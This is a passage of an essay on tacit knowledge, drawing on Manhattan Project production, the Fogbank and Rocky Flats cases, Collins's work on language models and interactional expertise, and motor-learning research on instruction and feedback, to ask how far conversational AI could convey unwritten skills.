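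Tennessee Eastman, the company that ran the plant, could not hire enough qualified people, so it recruited young women straight out of high school. Robert Livingston, who had come from Berkeley to work for the company, called it "more or less an act of faith" that suitable operators would turn up. About 10,000 women operated the machines, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*.

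The instructors told the women how to do the job but not what it was for. Sixty years later, Gladys Owens remembered a man telling her class that he could not say what they would be doing. Some of the women cried when they first saw the huge, noisy building. But Livingston said that once they were used to it, they ran the process with rather little supervision. At first each control panel had its own operator, and later one woman could look after as many as four panels.

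Nichols told Lawrence that the women were producing more than Lawrence's scientists. Lawrence thought he was crazy, but when they checked, Nichols was right. Lawrence said the scientists were not trying, so Nichols challenged him to make them try, and the women won the contest that followed. Nichols thought they won because they had been "trained like soldiers", while the scientists kept stopping to investigate small movements of the dials. The Department of Energy similarly says the women called a supervisor when something went wrong, and adds that they had a better touch on the controls.

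Nichols's story, as quoted by ANS Nuclear Cafe, includes no figures, and it is the kind of story a manager would enjoy telling about a Nobel laureate. It is therefore weak evidence of how large the women's advantage was. It is better evidence that they could do the job, which the plant's dependence on them also supports. Scientists had happened to run the machines first, but that did not show that the job required a degree.

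Most of what the women learned was relational knowledge that somebody did tell them. Lawrence's team ran each new unit until they learned how to operate it, and then the company trained the women. Part of the skill may have been somatic, given the remarks about touch. But if the scientists' main fault was constant fiddling, a better touch may have meant leaving the controls alone. Engineers also made the task easier by adjusting the meters so that the operators could aim for the same reading even when the uranium going into the machine changed.

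The training did not make the women calutron experts. They did not have to diagnose faults, and supervisors were there when a machine malfunctioned. The plant's output also depended on other people. Atomic Archive's *Progress at Oak Ridge* attributes the machines' growing reliability in the winter of 1944–45 to Tennessee Eastman's improvements in maintenance and chemistry.

### Sealing fuel for Hanford

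The plutonium came from reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, which the chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran. Physicists at the University of Chicago had done the early work. By January 1943 they had a working experimental reactor and were well on the way to a process for extracting plutonium, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 history of the project.

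The physicists' plans for a factory alarmed DuPont's managers. Johnston (2011), in *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible*, drew on the diary of Crawford Greenewalt, the DuPont manager who dealt with the Chicago laboratory, and found that DuPont saw signs of "engineering naïveté". One plan was to shut the reactor down after a month, wait for the radioactivity to fall and then take it all apart to recover the fuel. Industrial chemists would normally look for a process that could keep running.

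A physicist could have learned this preference for continuous production from a chemical engineer or a textbook. But the engineers could not simply take over, because they did not know enough nuclear physics and nobody had ever run a factory of this kind. Johnston found that both groups regarded the project, to varying degrees, as beyond their expertise. Greenewalt and his colleagues had to learn the basics of nuclear physics while criticising the physicists' designs.

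The fuel caused the most worrying production problem. The reactors used short pieces of uranium called slugs, and workers had to seal each one inside a metal can. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Oak Ridge, TN* compares the slugs with the barrier and explains that failure could stop the whole process. During construction of a smaller reactor at Oak Ridge in 1943, only one company was still working on the sealing, and its first results were mixed.

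People knew what a sealed slug had to do but very little about uranium as an industrial metal. According to *The metal fabrication program for the Clinton Engineer Works*, a document on the early studies, uranium had been almost "a laboratory curiosity". The project first had to find out how the metal behaved when shaped and machined. Metallurgists could not look up the answers because nobody had yet done the research.

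Metallurgists were also scarce. Albright recalls in *Prof. Albright's memoir of the Manhattan Project* that ten or twelve engineers worked on the sealing, and perhaps only one or two had degrees in metallurgical engineering. He later learned that most of the important work had taken place in Chicago. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, however, credits the Hanford process to two men, one of them Raymond Grills of DuPont. Secrecy kept many workers from seeing more than their own part of the project, which may explain some of the disagreement.

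The work later became routine. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John D. Smith*, Smith was an engineering graduate who arrived at Hanford in 1947 and made fuel there. He found the wartime sealing method boring, and he and his colleagues played about to pass the time. The work probably still took some practised manual skill, but there is no sign that each new worker had to repeat Grills and his colleagues' struggle.

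Hanford's wartime problems therefore came mainly from a lack of explicit knowledge. Other professions had some of this knowledge, and the rest did not yet exist. Relational and somatic knowledge probably mattered more later, when experienced workers trained new ones. None of the accounts describes that training in enough detail to show how much of it was spoken.

### Castings at Los Alamos

The plutonium bomb needed accurately shaped pieces of high explosive, which workers at Los Alamos made by casting. Although the basic design existed on paper, neither the armed forces nor industry had ever needed such precision from explosives, and many castings had to be rejected for cracks or other flaws. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist from Harvard, led the explosives work. His staff studied the explosives extensively and gradually learned to produce castings that were good enough.

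One would expect somatic skill to matter in casting. MacKenzie and Spinardi quote a judgment that making explosives for weapons is in many respects "as much an art as a science", but this judgment is about the weapons industry that grew up after the war, and another of their sources thought it might be too strong.

The rejected castings are not enough to determine how much of the trouble was somatic. Workers may have needed to develop a feel for the material, or the chemists may not yet have understood it well enough to give them the right instructions. Either problem would lead to bad castings at first and better ones after practice and research. To tell them apart, a historian would need to know whether, once the laboratory had a good procedure, new workers could succeed just by following it.

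### Missing disciplines, scale and organization

The wartime difficulties may have arisen because physicists lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, rather than tacit skill. The Chicago reactor plans and the shortage of metallurgists in Albright's group strongly support this explanation. It doesn't account for the problems with the barrier, which stumped industrial engineers as well as physicists, or for the lack of basic information about uranium metal. The two explanations also overlap. Taylor gave Los Alamos more than the published equations of fluid motion, because he knew which simple considerations mattered. Dennis makes a similar point about the whole project, that the first builders had no tacit knowledge of bombs but drew on a great deal of tacit knowledge from older branches of physics and chemistry.

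Scale accounts for much of the cost and many of the workers. In mid-1943 Oppenheimer tripled his estimate of how much uranium-235 a weapon would need, and Nichols had to expand Y-12, which eventually cost $427 million. The shortage of calutron operators was also mainly a problem of scale, since Berkeley had people who could run the machines but not nearly enough of them. Workers at Hanford made more than a million pieces of fuel, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. At that scale, a small defect rate that a laboratory would tolerate can be serious. But scale cannot explain why there was no suitable barrier in 1942, before anyone had begun to build the plant.

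Organization also made a large difference. Poor coordination slowed work on the barrier, and good management limited the damage from the delay. Groves had already backed several ways of producing material, and when the barrier was late he arranged for the plants to work in combination. Nichols then scheduled the flow of uranium between them to get the most out of them. DuPont was used to designing, building and running its own factories, so it could bring its designers, construction managers and operators together under one management.

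Good management depends partly on tacit knowledge. Groves had just overseen the construction of the Pentagon, and Dennis considers him an inspired choice for the bomb project because of the skills he brought. Some of those skills were probably collective, such as knowing how far to trust a contractor's promises, and people usually learn them by working on large projects. This makes it hard to separate poor organization from a lack of tacit skill as explanations for production problems, since a badly organized project may be one that lacks experienced managers.

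The standard histories document decisions and contracts better than work at the bench. Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson wrote *The New World* (1962), a later official history, with access to classified files. *Hewlett and Anderson 1962*, from The President and the Bomb, advises readers to treat the book as a "first draft" and adds that, by Hewlett's own account, officials could modify it. Johnston notes that the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the project after the war, made engineers almost invisible in its early years, and that historians have also played down their part. Machinists and operators were probably overlooked even more, so the lack of evidence for their tacit skill is only weak evidence that it was unimportant.

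Participants' memories have the opposite bias. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves called the plutonium work a greater venture into the unknown than the first voyage of Columbus. He had reason to make the achievement sound large, but Hanford's uncertainties were real, and much of the knowledge people lacked there was knowledge nobody had.

The wartime record therefore supports the tacit-skill explanation less than the growth of Los Alamos might suggest. The clearest example of experienced people passing a skill to large numbers of beginners is the operation of the calutrons. People with no background in physics learned it in ordinary training classes, with experienced staff close at hand.

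### Unsolved problems and unrecorded solutions

An adviser, human or machine, can help more when someone has already solved the learner's problem. In 1943, even an adviser who knew everything written or said about diffusion could not have told the Columbia researchers how to make their barrier. The adviser could have suggested ideas from other fields, pointed out mistakes in an experiment or helped interpret a failure, but somebody would still have had to do the experiments. By contrast, Lawrence's team had already learned to run the calutrons when the operators began training, so an instructor could pass on what the team had learned.

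Instrument making has both kinds of problem. A violin maker whose varnish keeps cracking can probably find another maker who has had the same trouble and knows the cause, even if neither has read about it. A maker who wants to reproduce the sound of a particular old Italian violin may find that experts disagree about what produces it, though talking to them may still save the maker from some unpromising experiments.

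All four wartime production problems now have solutions, so the years the first builders spent on them are a poor measure of how long a later group would need if it had those solutions. A group without them would still benefit from basic science that was missing in 1943, much of which is now in ordinary textbooks. But outsiders cannot use a solution that exists only in a closed archive or a retired worker's memory.

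A learner whose casting cracks often cannot tell whether nobody understands the cause or a worker in another building discovered it last year. An adviser who has talked to many practitioners is more likely to know that a solution exists. Even if the adviser doesn't know what the solution is, knowing that there is one can help the learner decide whether to keep asking or start experimenting.

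## Knowledge that could be told but was never written down

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could put into words but has not. Whether a conversational model can help with it depends mainly on whether that knowledge ever reached the text, images and recordings that the model's developers obtained, or what the learner shows the model. The model has only these sources and what it can infer from them, whereas a human adviser may also hear of a solution over lunch.

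Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* divides relational knowledge into five kinds, according to why it remains untold. People may be hiding it. They may find it easier to point to than to describe. There may be too much of it to list. One side may take it for granted without realizing the other lacks it. Or nobody may have noticed that it matters.

### Secrets, samples and long lists

People can give away a secret under questioning, as some of the laser builders did, but no question can get a secret from a model that never learned it. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, for example, the scientist Mark Chadwick led a project to document new research on the Manhattan Project's experiments. According to the laboratory, the group published 46 papers in a classified journal and 23 of those in an open one. A model trained on public text could have learned from the 23 but could only guess at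 the rest. Developers also restrict what their models will answer on nuclear subjects.

Pointing to examples is more promising. A violin maker teaching an apprentice about good varnish will probably hold two instruments up to a window instead of describing them. A learner using a model that accepts images can photograph a patch of varnish and ask what is wrong with it. But the model will recognize the fault only if other people have recorded and named similar faults, and workshops tend to photograph the work they are proud of.

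Of this kind of knowledge, a model is best suited to conveying long lists. The storeman in an old repair shop may know where several thousand parts are and which of them will fit a machine from another manufacturer. He could tell anyone any one of these facts, but no employer would pay him to write them all down, and no apprentice would read the result. If somebody does record the list and give it to a model, the model can supply each item when it is needed.

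### The Rocky Flats boxes

The United States has a large collection of this sort from Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, from 1952 to 1989. The plant made most of the pits in the American stockpile. Its records fill hundreds of boxes in a vault in Denver. Coggeshall (2020) writes in *Raiders of the Lost Archive* that the plant "documented everything along the way", and lists notebooks, welding procedures and technical illustrations among the records.

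That is probably too generous. In an old press article copied by the Los Alamos Study Group, the head of a weapons laboratory's simulation programme admitted that people working to deadlines had not recorded many things or updated their drawings. He was talking about a laboratory, but workers in a busy factory would have been tempted to do the same.

Even with these records, work to make pits again has gone slowly. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, plans to make 80 a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *NNSA Does Not Have a Comprehensive Schedule or Cost Estimate* (2023) that NNSA lacked a full schedule or cost estimate for the plan. In April 2026, GAO recorded that there was still no cost estimate that met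 its standards. GAO had asked for a complete schedule of the plutonium work as early as 2020, and NNSA had still not produced one, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

The law required at least 10 pits in the 2024 fiscal year, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026. When The Washington Times (2025) asked whether the agency had met the requirement, a spokesman declined to answer, citing classification. In April 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright confirmed to Congress that Los Alamos had "just begun" production (Salem, 2026, in *EnergySec*). Auditors now expect the plant at the other site to start operating only in 2035, according to *GAO* (2026) by SRS Watch, a group that monitors that site.

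The audits covered construction, schedules and budgets, so they cannot show how much of the delay comes from lost skill. GAO's *Assessments of NNSA Major Projects* (2026) covers 28 large building projects with a combined cost of more than $30 billion, and finds that overruns on those under way have grown since 2023. A model that had read every box of Rocky Flats records might save the engineers a lot of searching, but they would still have to wait for the buildings to be finished.

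### When only one side takes something for granted

Conversation seems well suited to the fourth kind, where the expert leaves out something they consider too obvious to mention, as the grandmother did when her recipe didn't say the butter should be soft. Unlike a written recipe, a conversational AI can ask the learner what the butter was like.

But to ask that question, the model must have learned that butter can be the problem. Experts who write for one another leave out what they all know, so the model's sources may have the same gap as the recipe. Open communities often fill this gap by accident. Beginners post pictures of flat cakes on baking forums, more experienced bakers ask about the butter, and a model can later learn from the exchange. A trade that teaches its beginners in private doesn't create this public record.

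In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Harry Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne tested whether models notice what a question leaves unsaid. They adapted the Monty Hall problem, in which a game show contestant chooses one of three boxes. One contains a car and the other two contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different box to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players were the few survivors of an apocalypse. In April 2025, all 20 models tested advised switching, while all ten people whose answers the researchers counted considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

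The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because the researchers left out four of the 14 human replies, two that gave no reasons and two that disputed the solution to the original puzzle. Even if none of those four people had thought of the goat, ten out of 14 is far better than none out of 20. The models may have treated the question as a standard puzzle in which the car is always the prize. If so, they still failed to see which detail mattered, and a good teacher has to see that detail in a learner's account of what went wrong. The test can't show how models of late 2026 would do.

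### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in the W76, a warhead carried by American submarines. The United States made it in the 1980s, then stopped and closed the plant. In 2000 the NNSA decided to resume production to refurbish the warheads. Most of the people from the original production "were no longer available", according to a 2009 article in Los Alamos's weapons journal quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Staff had to reconstruct the process from historical records and build a new facility.

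GAO auditors wrote in a March 2009 report, quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, that the agency had lost the knowledge because it had kept few records and almost all the expert staff had retired or left. By March 2007 engineers had a tentative process, but the material had problems in the final tests. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* recounts that the agency then made the work a major priority, failed again, and found a workable method about a year later, after spending another $69 million.

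The solution depended on one small factor in the old process, according to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, a campaign group's commentary on the Los Alamos article. Historic Mysteries, a popular website and a much weaker source, adds that the original makers had not known this factor was important, and that newer working methods had removed it. If this is right, Fogbank belongs to the fifth kind of relational knowledge, the kind that nobody has recognized, and asking the retired workers about the factor would not have helped because they did not know it mattered either.

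Something similar can happen when a bakery replaces an old wooden trough with a steel one. If yeast in the wood flavoured the bread, the bread will change even though the recipe stays the same. A baker who had used the old trough could not explain the change, but might remember that it began when the new trough arrived. The Fogbank engineers had lost most of the people who might have remembered such a change.

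The old records did not state the answer, so a model could not have looked it up there. If people had recorded both the old and new processes in enough detail, a model could have compared them and listed the differences for the engineers to test. A long list of small differences would help only a group able to test them. Once somebody has found the cause and written it down, the knowledge becomes explicit, and any model with access to the document can repeat it.

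People still disagree about how much of the delay was due to lost knowledge. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late, and the Arms Control Association blames an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight. GAO found that the agency had drawn up a plan to deal with the risk from Fogbank but did not manage that risk effectively. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation therefore argues that the episode shows bad management rather than a shortage of expertise. In a reply that the Center published, the agency said that any new production line for a complex material runs into such trouble and that retirements made it worse.

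These explanations are compatible. Managers who knew that the experts had gone should have allowed more time, and because they didn't, the loss was more expensive. There was also a political reason to exaggerate the loss. Nuclear Watch New Mexico points out that people had cited the loss as an argument for designing new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. The case is good evidence that people who work from records can fail because of an unrecognized factor, but the $69 million and the year's delay are poor measures of what the missing knowledge was worth.

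### Learning to talk like an insider

Collins also thinks that people can learn a great deal about a practice just by talking with those who do it. He calls the ability to talk competently about a practice without being able to carry it out interactional expertise. He acquired it himself over 45 years among the physicists who detect gravitational waves, without doing their experiments. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, mentions that he twice passed a test of whether he could be taken for one of them.

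This test is the imitation game. A judge from the community puts written questions to two hidden respondents, a real member and a pretender. The pretender passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. The game is a version of Alan Turing's test for machines, and a model can take the pretender's place. Many such experiments test only whether a model can pass for a human in general. *Who are you?* (2026) describes one in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games when its instructions gave it a personality to play.

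Rock climbing is closer to a craft. In *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) let climbers ask ChatGPT-4 whatever they thought would expose it. The model passed in several areas but failed on bodily experience. Its answers got the facts and slang right, but Segersven and Henttonen (2026) recall in *Cultural Competence in Context* that it could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. This was a pilot study, and the model is now old, so newer ones may do better.

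In May 2026 Segersven and Henttonen ran a game of their own in Finnish, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the pretender. They expected it to fail, because there is less Finnish than English to train on and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They scored the judges with an identification ratio:

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A score of 1 means the judges were always right, and 0 means they did no better than chance. Of 36 final judgments, 17 were correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, which gives a score of 0.03. With so few games, the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.3 and 0.36, so the judges may have had some ability that the experiment was too small to detect.

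In 23 rounds the judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer. They were right in only two of those rounds and wrong in 15. Whether a machine passes therefore depends partly on what the judge thinks machines cannot do. A judge from a closed trade might ask better questions, because much of what its members say to one another has never been public.

These experiments don't measure teaching. To do that, they would have to test what a learner can do afterwards. A model could convince climbers that it climbs and still give a beginner poor advice, like the informants who had never built the laser they described. Interactional expertise is still useful to a learner, because somebody who can talk with practitioners can explain their vocabulary, describe the problems they usually worry about and help the learner work out what to ask them.

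### Collins on language models and his critics

Collins takes language models more seriously than he took earlier artificial intelligence. He thinks they come closer to human socialization than any previous machine because they learn from a society's language instead of from rules written by programmers. His objection is that they learn from the internet, where sound and worthless claims can look alike. Children learn what is true in a family, and scientists learn it in small groups whose members trust one another and are careful about admitting strangers. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One did not exist, as far as he could see, and two were altered titles of books by other people.

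Collins and Thorne also argue that a model that learns from writing is always behind, because new knowledge begins in conversation within a small group and gets into print later, if at all. They argue that a newcomer to a laboratory with a working TEA laser could pick up the right way to mount a component without anyone there understanding why it worked. Each such piece of knowledge can eventually become explicit, but scientists keep producing more.

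They also describe how physicists decide what to ignore. Collins once sent a few gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper that attacked the usual design of their detectors. The physicists decided not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal. A model might reach the same verdict from the statistics of published text, but it would then tend to reject all new ideas, including the occasional good one, because nobody has written much about them.

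This argument is strongest for frontier research. Nuclear weapons are an old technology, so the people who make them have had decades to write things down. But much of that writing is classified, which makes it nearly the same as unwritten for a model trained on public text. A laboratory could still give the documents to its own model.

A referee told Collins that his paper was out of date before it was published, because a newer ChatGPT no longer attributed made-up books to him. Collins replied that developers could have fixed that one fault by checking titles against a list, and that critics need to know how an improvement works before they can tell what it means. Collins's demand is reasonable, but companies rarely explain their methods, so his critics may be unable to meet it even when they are right.

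Collins and Thorne accept that better design and training can improve models, but they attribute much of the apparent growth in cleverness to people writing down the answers. They predicted that models would solve the goat puzzle within a year or two of its publication because people would discuss it online. If later models solve it, this will not show whether they were trained on the answer or reasoned better. A fairer test would be to keep a new puzzle private and give it to older and newer models at the same time.

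Vasilaki (2025), in *In Dialogue with Intelligence*, takes the more favourable view that models are collective human knowledge that people draw out through dialogue, so what a user gets depends on how the exchange goes. If she is right, a persistent learner might obtain something that no single document states. Her evidence comes largely from her own long dialogue with ChatGPT-4, which is too little to show how often this happens.

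*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* compares models with print, libraries of images and internet search, which give people access to what others have created. It argues that models also reorganize this material. A model might therefore connect a potter's remark about damp clay with a chemist's paper on drying, even though neither author had read the other. This is the best reason to expect a model to supply some knowledge that nobody wrote down in one place, although somebody must still have recorded the pieces.

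Collins has not softened his view since. *More problems of large language models* (2026), a sequel to his 2024 article, sorts language models' failures into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to the models' sources of information. But a list of failures does not show how often they occur, which a learner would need to know to decide whether to rely on a model.

### Interviewing people before they leave

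If knowledge is missing mainly because it never reached the model's sources, an employer can try to add it. Programmers tried this in the 1980s and 1990s by interviewing experts and turning their answers into computer rules. Collins explains that the resulting programs, called expert systems, stayed fixed while the world changed and failed when questions required tacit knowledge. The experts had described their work as an outsider would see it, and the rules left out their sense of when to break a rule.

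A conversational model could be a better interviewer. Suppose a dairy's cheesemaker is about to retire. A model could question her for months, look at the curd through a camera while she points, and ask questions that would embarrass a colleague. It would not have to turn her answers into rules, and her successor could use it to search the record later. This should work well for long lists and for things she takes for granted. She might still keep a few tricks to herself, especially if she suspected that the dairy wanted to replace her.

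Collins and Thorne think that a model might one day join a community of experts and learn from their talk, as Collins did among the physicists. They doubt that recording more speech would be enough, because people learn in stages, and each stage prepares them to understand the next. Collins never had a physicist's general training, and he believes he lacks some of the physicists' judgment because of it.

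An interviewer or listener cannot collect what the cheesemaker does not know she is doing. Her cheese may depend on a draught from a badly fitting door, which she would have no reason to mention. If the dairy started recording before anyone repaired the door, a camera or thermometer might capture the draught by chance, and a model might later connect it with a change in the cheese.

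## What verbal instruction does for manual skill

The cheesemaker also has manual skill, such as knowing how hard to press the curd and when to stop. Somatic knowledge of this kind is hard to describe, yet violin teachers, tennis coaches and surgeons spend much of a lesson explaining and correcting. Researchers who study motor learning, or how people acquire skilled movements, have tested the effects of some of this instruction.

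They distinguish performance during practice from learning. In a retention test, learners repeat the task later, without the teaching they had in practice. In a transfer test, they try a new version of the task or do it under new conditions. A piano pupil may keep an even rhythm while her teacher counts aloud but lose it when she plays alone a week later. In that case, the counting improved her performance during the lesson but produced little retention. A pupil who keeps an even rhythm in a piece she has never played before shows transfer.

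### The stages of learning a skill

In 1967, the psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner divided skill learning into three phases, which Masters (1992) summarizes in *Implicit knowledge, stress and skill failure*. In the first, cognitive phase, a beginner relies on facts and rules and moves slowly, erratically and with much effort. In the associative phase, the learner refines the movement and makes fewer errors. In the final, autonomous phase, the movement is fast and smooth, and the performer hardly thinks about it and often cannot describe it.

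Instruction has a different use in each phase. A beginner on the cello needs to hear how to hold the bow and what sound to aim for. Later, the teacher can name a fault the pupil hears but cannot trace, such as a bow that drifts towards the fingerboard. Once playing is automatic, talking about the movement helps less and may do harm. Masters cites a suggestion that pianists play worse when asked to describe what their hands are doing, and an earlier study that found evidence of this. An expert who wants to change her technique may still need instruction, because she is a beginner again at that part of the skill.

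Instruction can also teach people to talk about a task without helping them do it. In a 1984 experiment that Masters describes, the psychologists Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent asked people to control the output of an imaginary sugar factory by changing inputs such as the number of workers. Practice made people better at controlling the factory but no better at answering written questions about it. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control. The instructed group had gained something like interactional expertise, though the task was not manual, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about manual skill.

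### Learning to putt with and without rules

Masters wanted to know whether people could learn a movement without learning rules for it, and whether such a skill would hold up better under pressure. Psychologists call learning explicit if it produces rules the learner can state, and implicit if it produces few or none. Masters recruited 40 people who had never learned to putt and divided them into five groups of eight. Over four days, each person made 400 uphill putts from 1.5 metres.

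One group read instructions from golf coaching books before each session. Two groups had no instructions and called out random letters in time with a metronome while putting, which left them little attention for working out rules. The last two groups simply practised. When Masters later asked everyone to write down what they had noticed about putting well, the instructed group listed the most rules and the groups that had called out letters listed the fewest.

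On the fifth day, Masters dropped the letter-calling task and put three groups under pressure: the instructed group, one of the letter-calling groups and one that had simply practised. He told them that their £12 payment could rise to £15 or fall to £1, depending on how a golf expert behind a one-way mirror judged their putting. The expert was fake, and his coughs were a recording.

The letter-callers under pressure kept improving, about as much as those not under pressure. The instructed group holed fewer putts than the day before, but this drop was not statistically significant on its own. Masters found a clear difference only when he combined the instructed group with the pressured group that had simply practised, and compared their change with that of the other three groups (p = .001). He cautioned that the results were trends. *Motor learning in golf*, a review of later research, reports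 the decline without this caution. It also describes an experiment with 32 novices in which all the groups improved and the implicit and explicit learners did not differ.

Mullen, Hardy and Jones objected in *Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress* that the letter-callers may have improved on the last day only because they no longer had a second task. Masters had included the unpressured letter-callers to check for this. If pressure had damaged the skill, the pressured letter-callers should have improved less than the unpressured ones, and they didn't. But with only eight people in each group, he could easily have missed moderate damage.

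After the first day, the groups that simply practised putted about as well as the instructed group, so the coaching books had given no obvious advantage. The practice-only group that was put under pressure declined about as much as the instructed group. Its members had worked out rules for themselves, and these seem to have caused as much trouble as rules from a book. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against telling people rules, since most learners will find some anyway. It also tested only written instructions that were the same for everyone, without a coach to watch learners and comment on their particular faults.

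Masters thought that pressure makes people use the rules they know to control an automatic movement consciously, which disrupts it. His novices' putting was hardly automatic yet. They holed about 42 per cent of their putts on the fourth day, whereas good golfers in an earlier study had holed 78 per cent from the same distance, though not up a slope. Other psychologists think that pressure mainly distracts people. *Putting Pressure on Theories of Choking* argues that neither explanation is enough and that some failures may have other causes.

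Kal, Prosée and colleagues (2018), in *Does implicit motor learning lead to greater automatization of motor skills*, examined whether implicit learning makes a skill more automatic. They looked for experiments in which learners, once practice was over, had to perform the movement while doing something else. One measure was the percentage of performance that people lost to the second task:

cost = (score alone − score with second task) / score alone × 100

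Someone who holes 50 putts normally and 40 while counting backwards performs 20 per cent worse with the added task. Kal and colleagues found 25 trials with 39 comparisons between implicit and explicit learning. Most showed no difference, while nine favoured implicit learning on at least one measure and two favoured explicit learning. The reviewers could not judge how far bias had affected the trials because their methods were poorly reported.

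Some of the research has worse problems. *A critical re-analysis of six implicit learning papers* found mathematically impossible numbers in several papers by one set of authors. The reported differences between groups were often more than 100 times the normal variation between people, and even a difference equal to that variation would be large. These six papers are another reason not to expect much from implicit methods, though they do not discredit the whole field.

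Implicit teaching can use words. Kal and colleagues count analogy as an implicit method. The coach replaces a list of rules with a single image, such as telling a beginner in basketball to shoot as if putting cookies into a jar on a high shelf. This suggests the height and shape of the whole movement without mentioning the elbow or wrist. But it works only for a learner who has reached up to a shelf before, because the words depend on a movement the learner can already make.

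### Attention to the movement or its effect

A coach also has to decide where to direct a learner's attention. In the putting study *Do the effects last?*, researchers sometimes told people to concentrate on the pendulum-like movement of their arms and sometimes on that of the club. Attention to the body is called an internal focus, and attention to the effect of the movement is called an external focus.

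Gabriele Wulf and her colleagues began this line of research in 1998 with two experiments, described in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus* (McKay, Corson and colleagues, 2024). People on a ski simulator learned better when they focused on its wheels than when they focused on their feet. People on a balance platform also learned better when they focused on markers on the platform rather than on their feet. Wulf later proposed that an external focus directs the body towards its goal and keeps people from thinking about themselves in ways that interfere.

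Dozens of studies followed. *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues, 2021), which Wulf co-wrote, combined their results. It measured the advantage of an external focus with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. For immediate performance (73 studies, 1,824 participants), g was 0.26. For retention it was 0.58, which would put the average learner with an external focus ahead of about 72 per cent of learners with an internal one.

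McKay and colleagues suspected that these averages were too high because studies with disappointing results had often gone unpublished. They reanalysed the same data with 36 statistical models that made different assumptions about the effect and about which results were missing, and gave more weight to the models that fitted the data better. The estimated advantage fell to 0.01 for performance, 0.15 for retention and 0.09 for transfer.

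Chua and colleagues argued that unpublished studies could not explain away the effect, because the average was still positive after they set aside all the significant results in favour of an external focus. McKay and colleagues replied that this check assumes all the remaining kinds of result were equally likely to go unpublished. If researchers were most likely to abandon studies that favoured an internal focus, the average of the remaining studies would still be too high.

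McKay and colleagues' case that an external focus has no effect is stronger for performance than for retention. The data favoured no effect by nearly six to one for performance, but by only 1.3 to 1 for retention. The plausible values for retention ran from −0.17 to 0.74, a range that includes Chua and colleagues' estimate. It is therefore still unclear whether an external focus helps people retain a skill, which is what a teacher most needs to know.

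The average may also be a poor guide to any particular lesson. Zeng, Zhang and Wang (2026) reanalysed the same results in *Beyond the pooled mean* and view them more favourably, but they found that the range in which a new study's result would probably fall always included zero. Nobody has worked out which tasks or learners account for the variation. *The farther, the better?* combined 20 studies and found an advantage of 0.3 for attending to a more distant effect, such as the target instead of the dart, but McKay and colleagues' corrected estimate for distance was about zero.

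A violin teacher can easily try saying "listen for an even sound" instead of "keep your wrist loose" and see which works for each pupil, but the research doesn't justify telling every pupil to stop thinking about her wrist.

### Feedback that learners come to depend on

Giving learners feedback on every attempt, as many teachers want to do, improves performance during practice but can make retention worse, according to the guidance hypothesis that motor-learning researchers developed in the 1980s. *It Pays to Go Off-Track* explains that learners may come to rely on the feedback and ignore what they can see and feel for themselves. They then don't learn to detect their own errors, and do worse once the teacher stops helping.

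*Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* fits this prediction fairly well. In bandwidth feedback, the coach comments only on errors larger than a set limit. Both groups made fewer errors during practice, but the group with less frequent feedback did better in retention tests, including a delayed one. A coach who judged the methods only by practice could have missed the difference.

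Less feedback is not always better, however. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people practised balancing with feedback on all, 67 per cent or 33 per cent of their attempts. Only the 67 per cent group improved significantly and kept the improvement. The 33 per cent group made no significant gain. The group with feedback on every attempt did not improve either, and had got worse by the retention test.

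Another experiment found the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned an unfamiliar way of coordinating the joints of one arm while hearing a sound that indicated how well they were doing. Those who heard it on every attempt retained the movement better, both immediately and later, than those who heard it on half their attempts. Possibly the movement was so unfamiliar that learners could not yet judge it by feel, so they had nothing to rely on when the sound stopped.

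The research on children is also thin. *How can instructions and feedback with external focus be shaped* found seven studies on how often to give feedback. Only three used similar tasks, and one of those reported no summary statistics. A sensible teacher would probably comment often at first and less often later, and would sometimes ask the pupil what went wrong before commenting. The evidence is too weak to show how quickly to reduce the comments.

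### Learning by watching

Coaches can often show a movement they cannot describe. *Use of Observational Learning to Promote Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* covers 14 studies that compared lessons with and without demonstrations, and 11 of them found that demonstrations helped. This count gives little indication of how much they helped, but it suggests that the benefit extends beyond the laboratory.

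*Looking to Learn*, a paper on the golf swing, reports that researchers found no difference between live and video demonstrations for a springboard dive, or between live and animated ones for a handstand. So for at least some movements, learners can gain as much from a demonstration without the expert in the room. However, the important features of these movements are visible, unlike the pressure of a violinist's bow.

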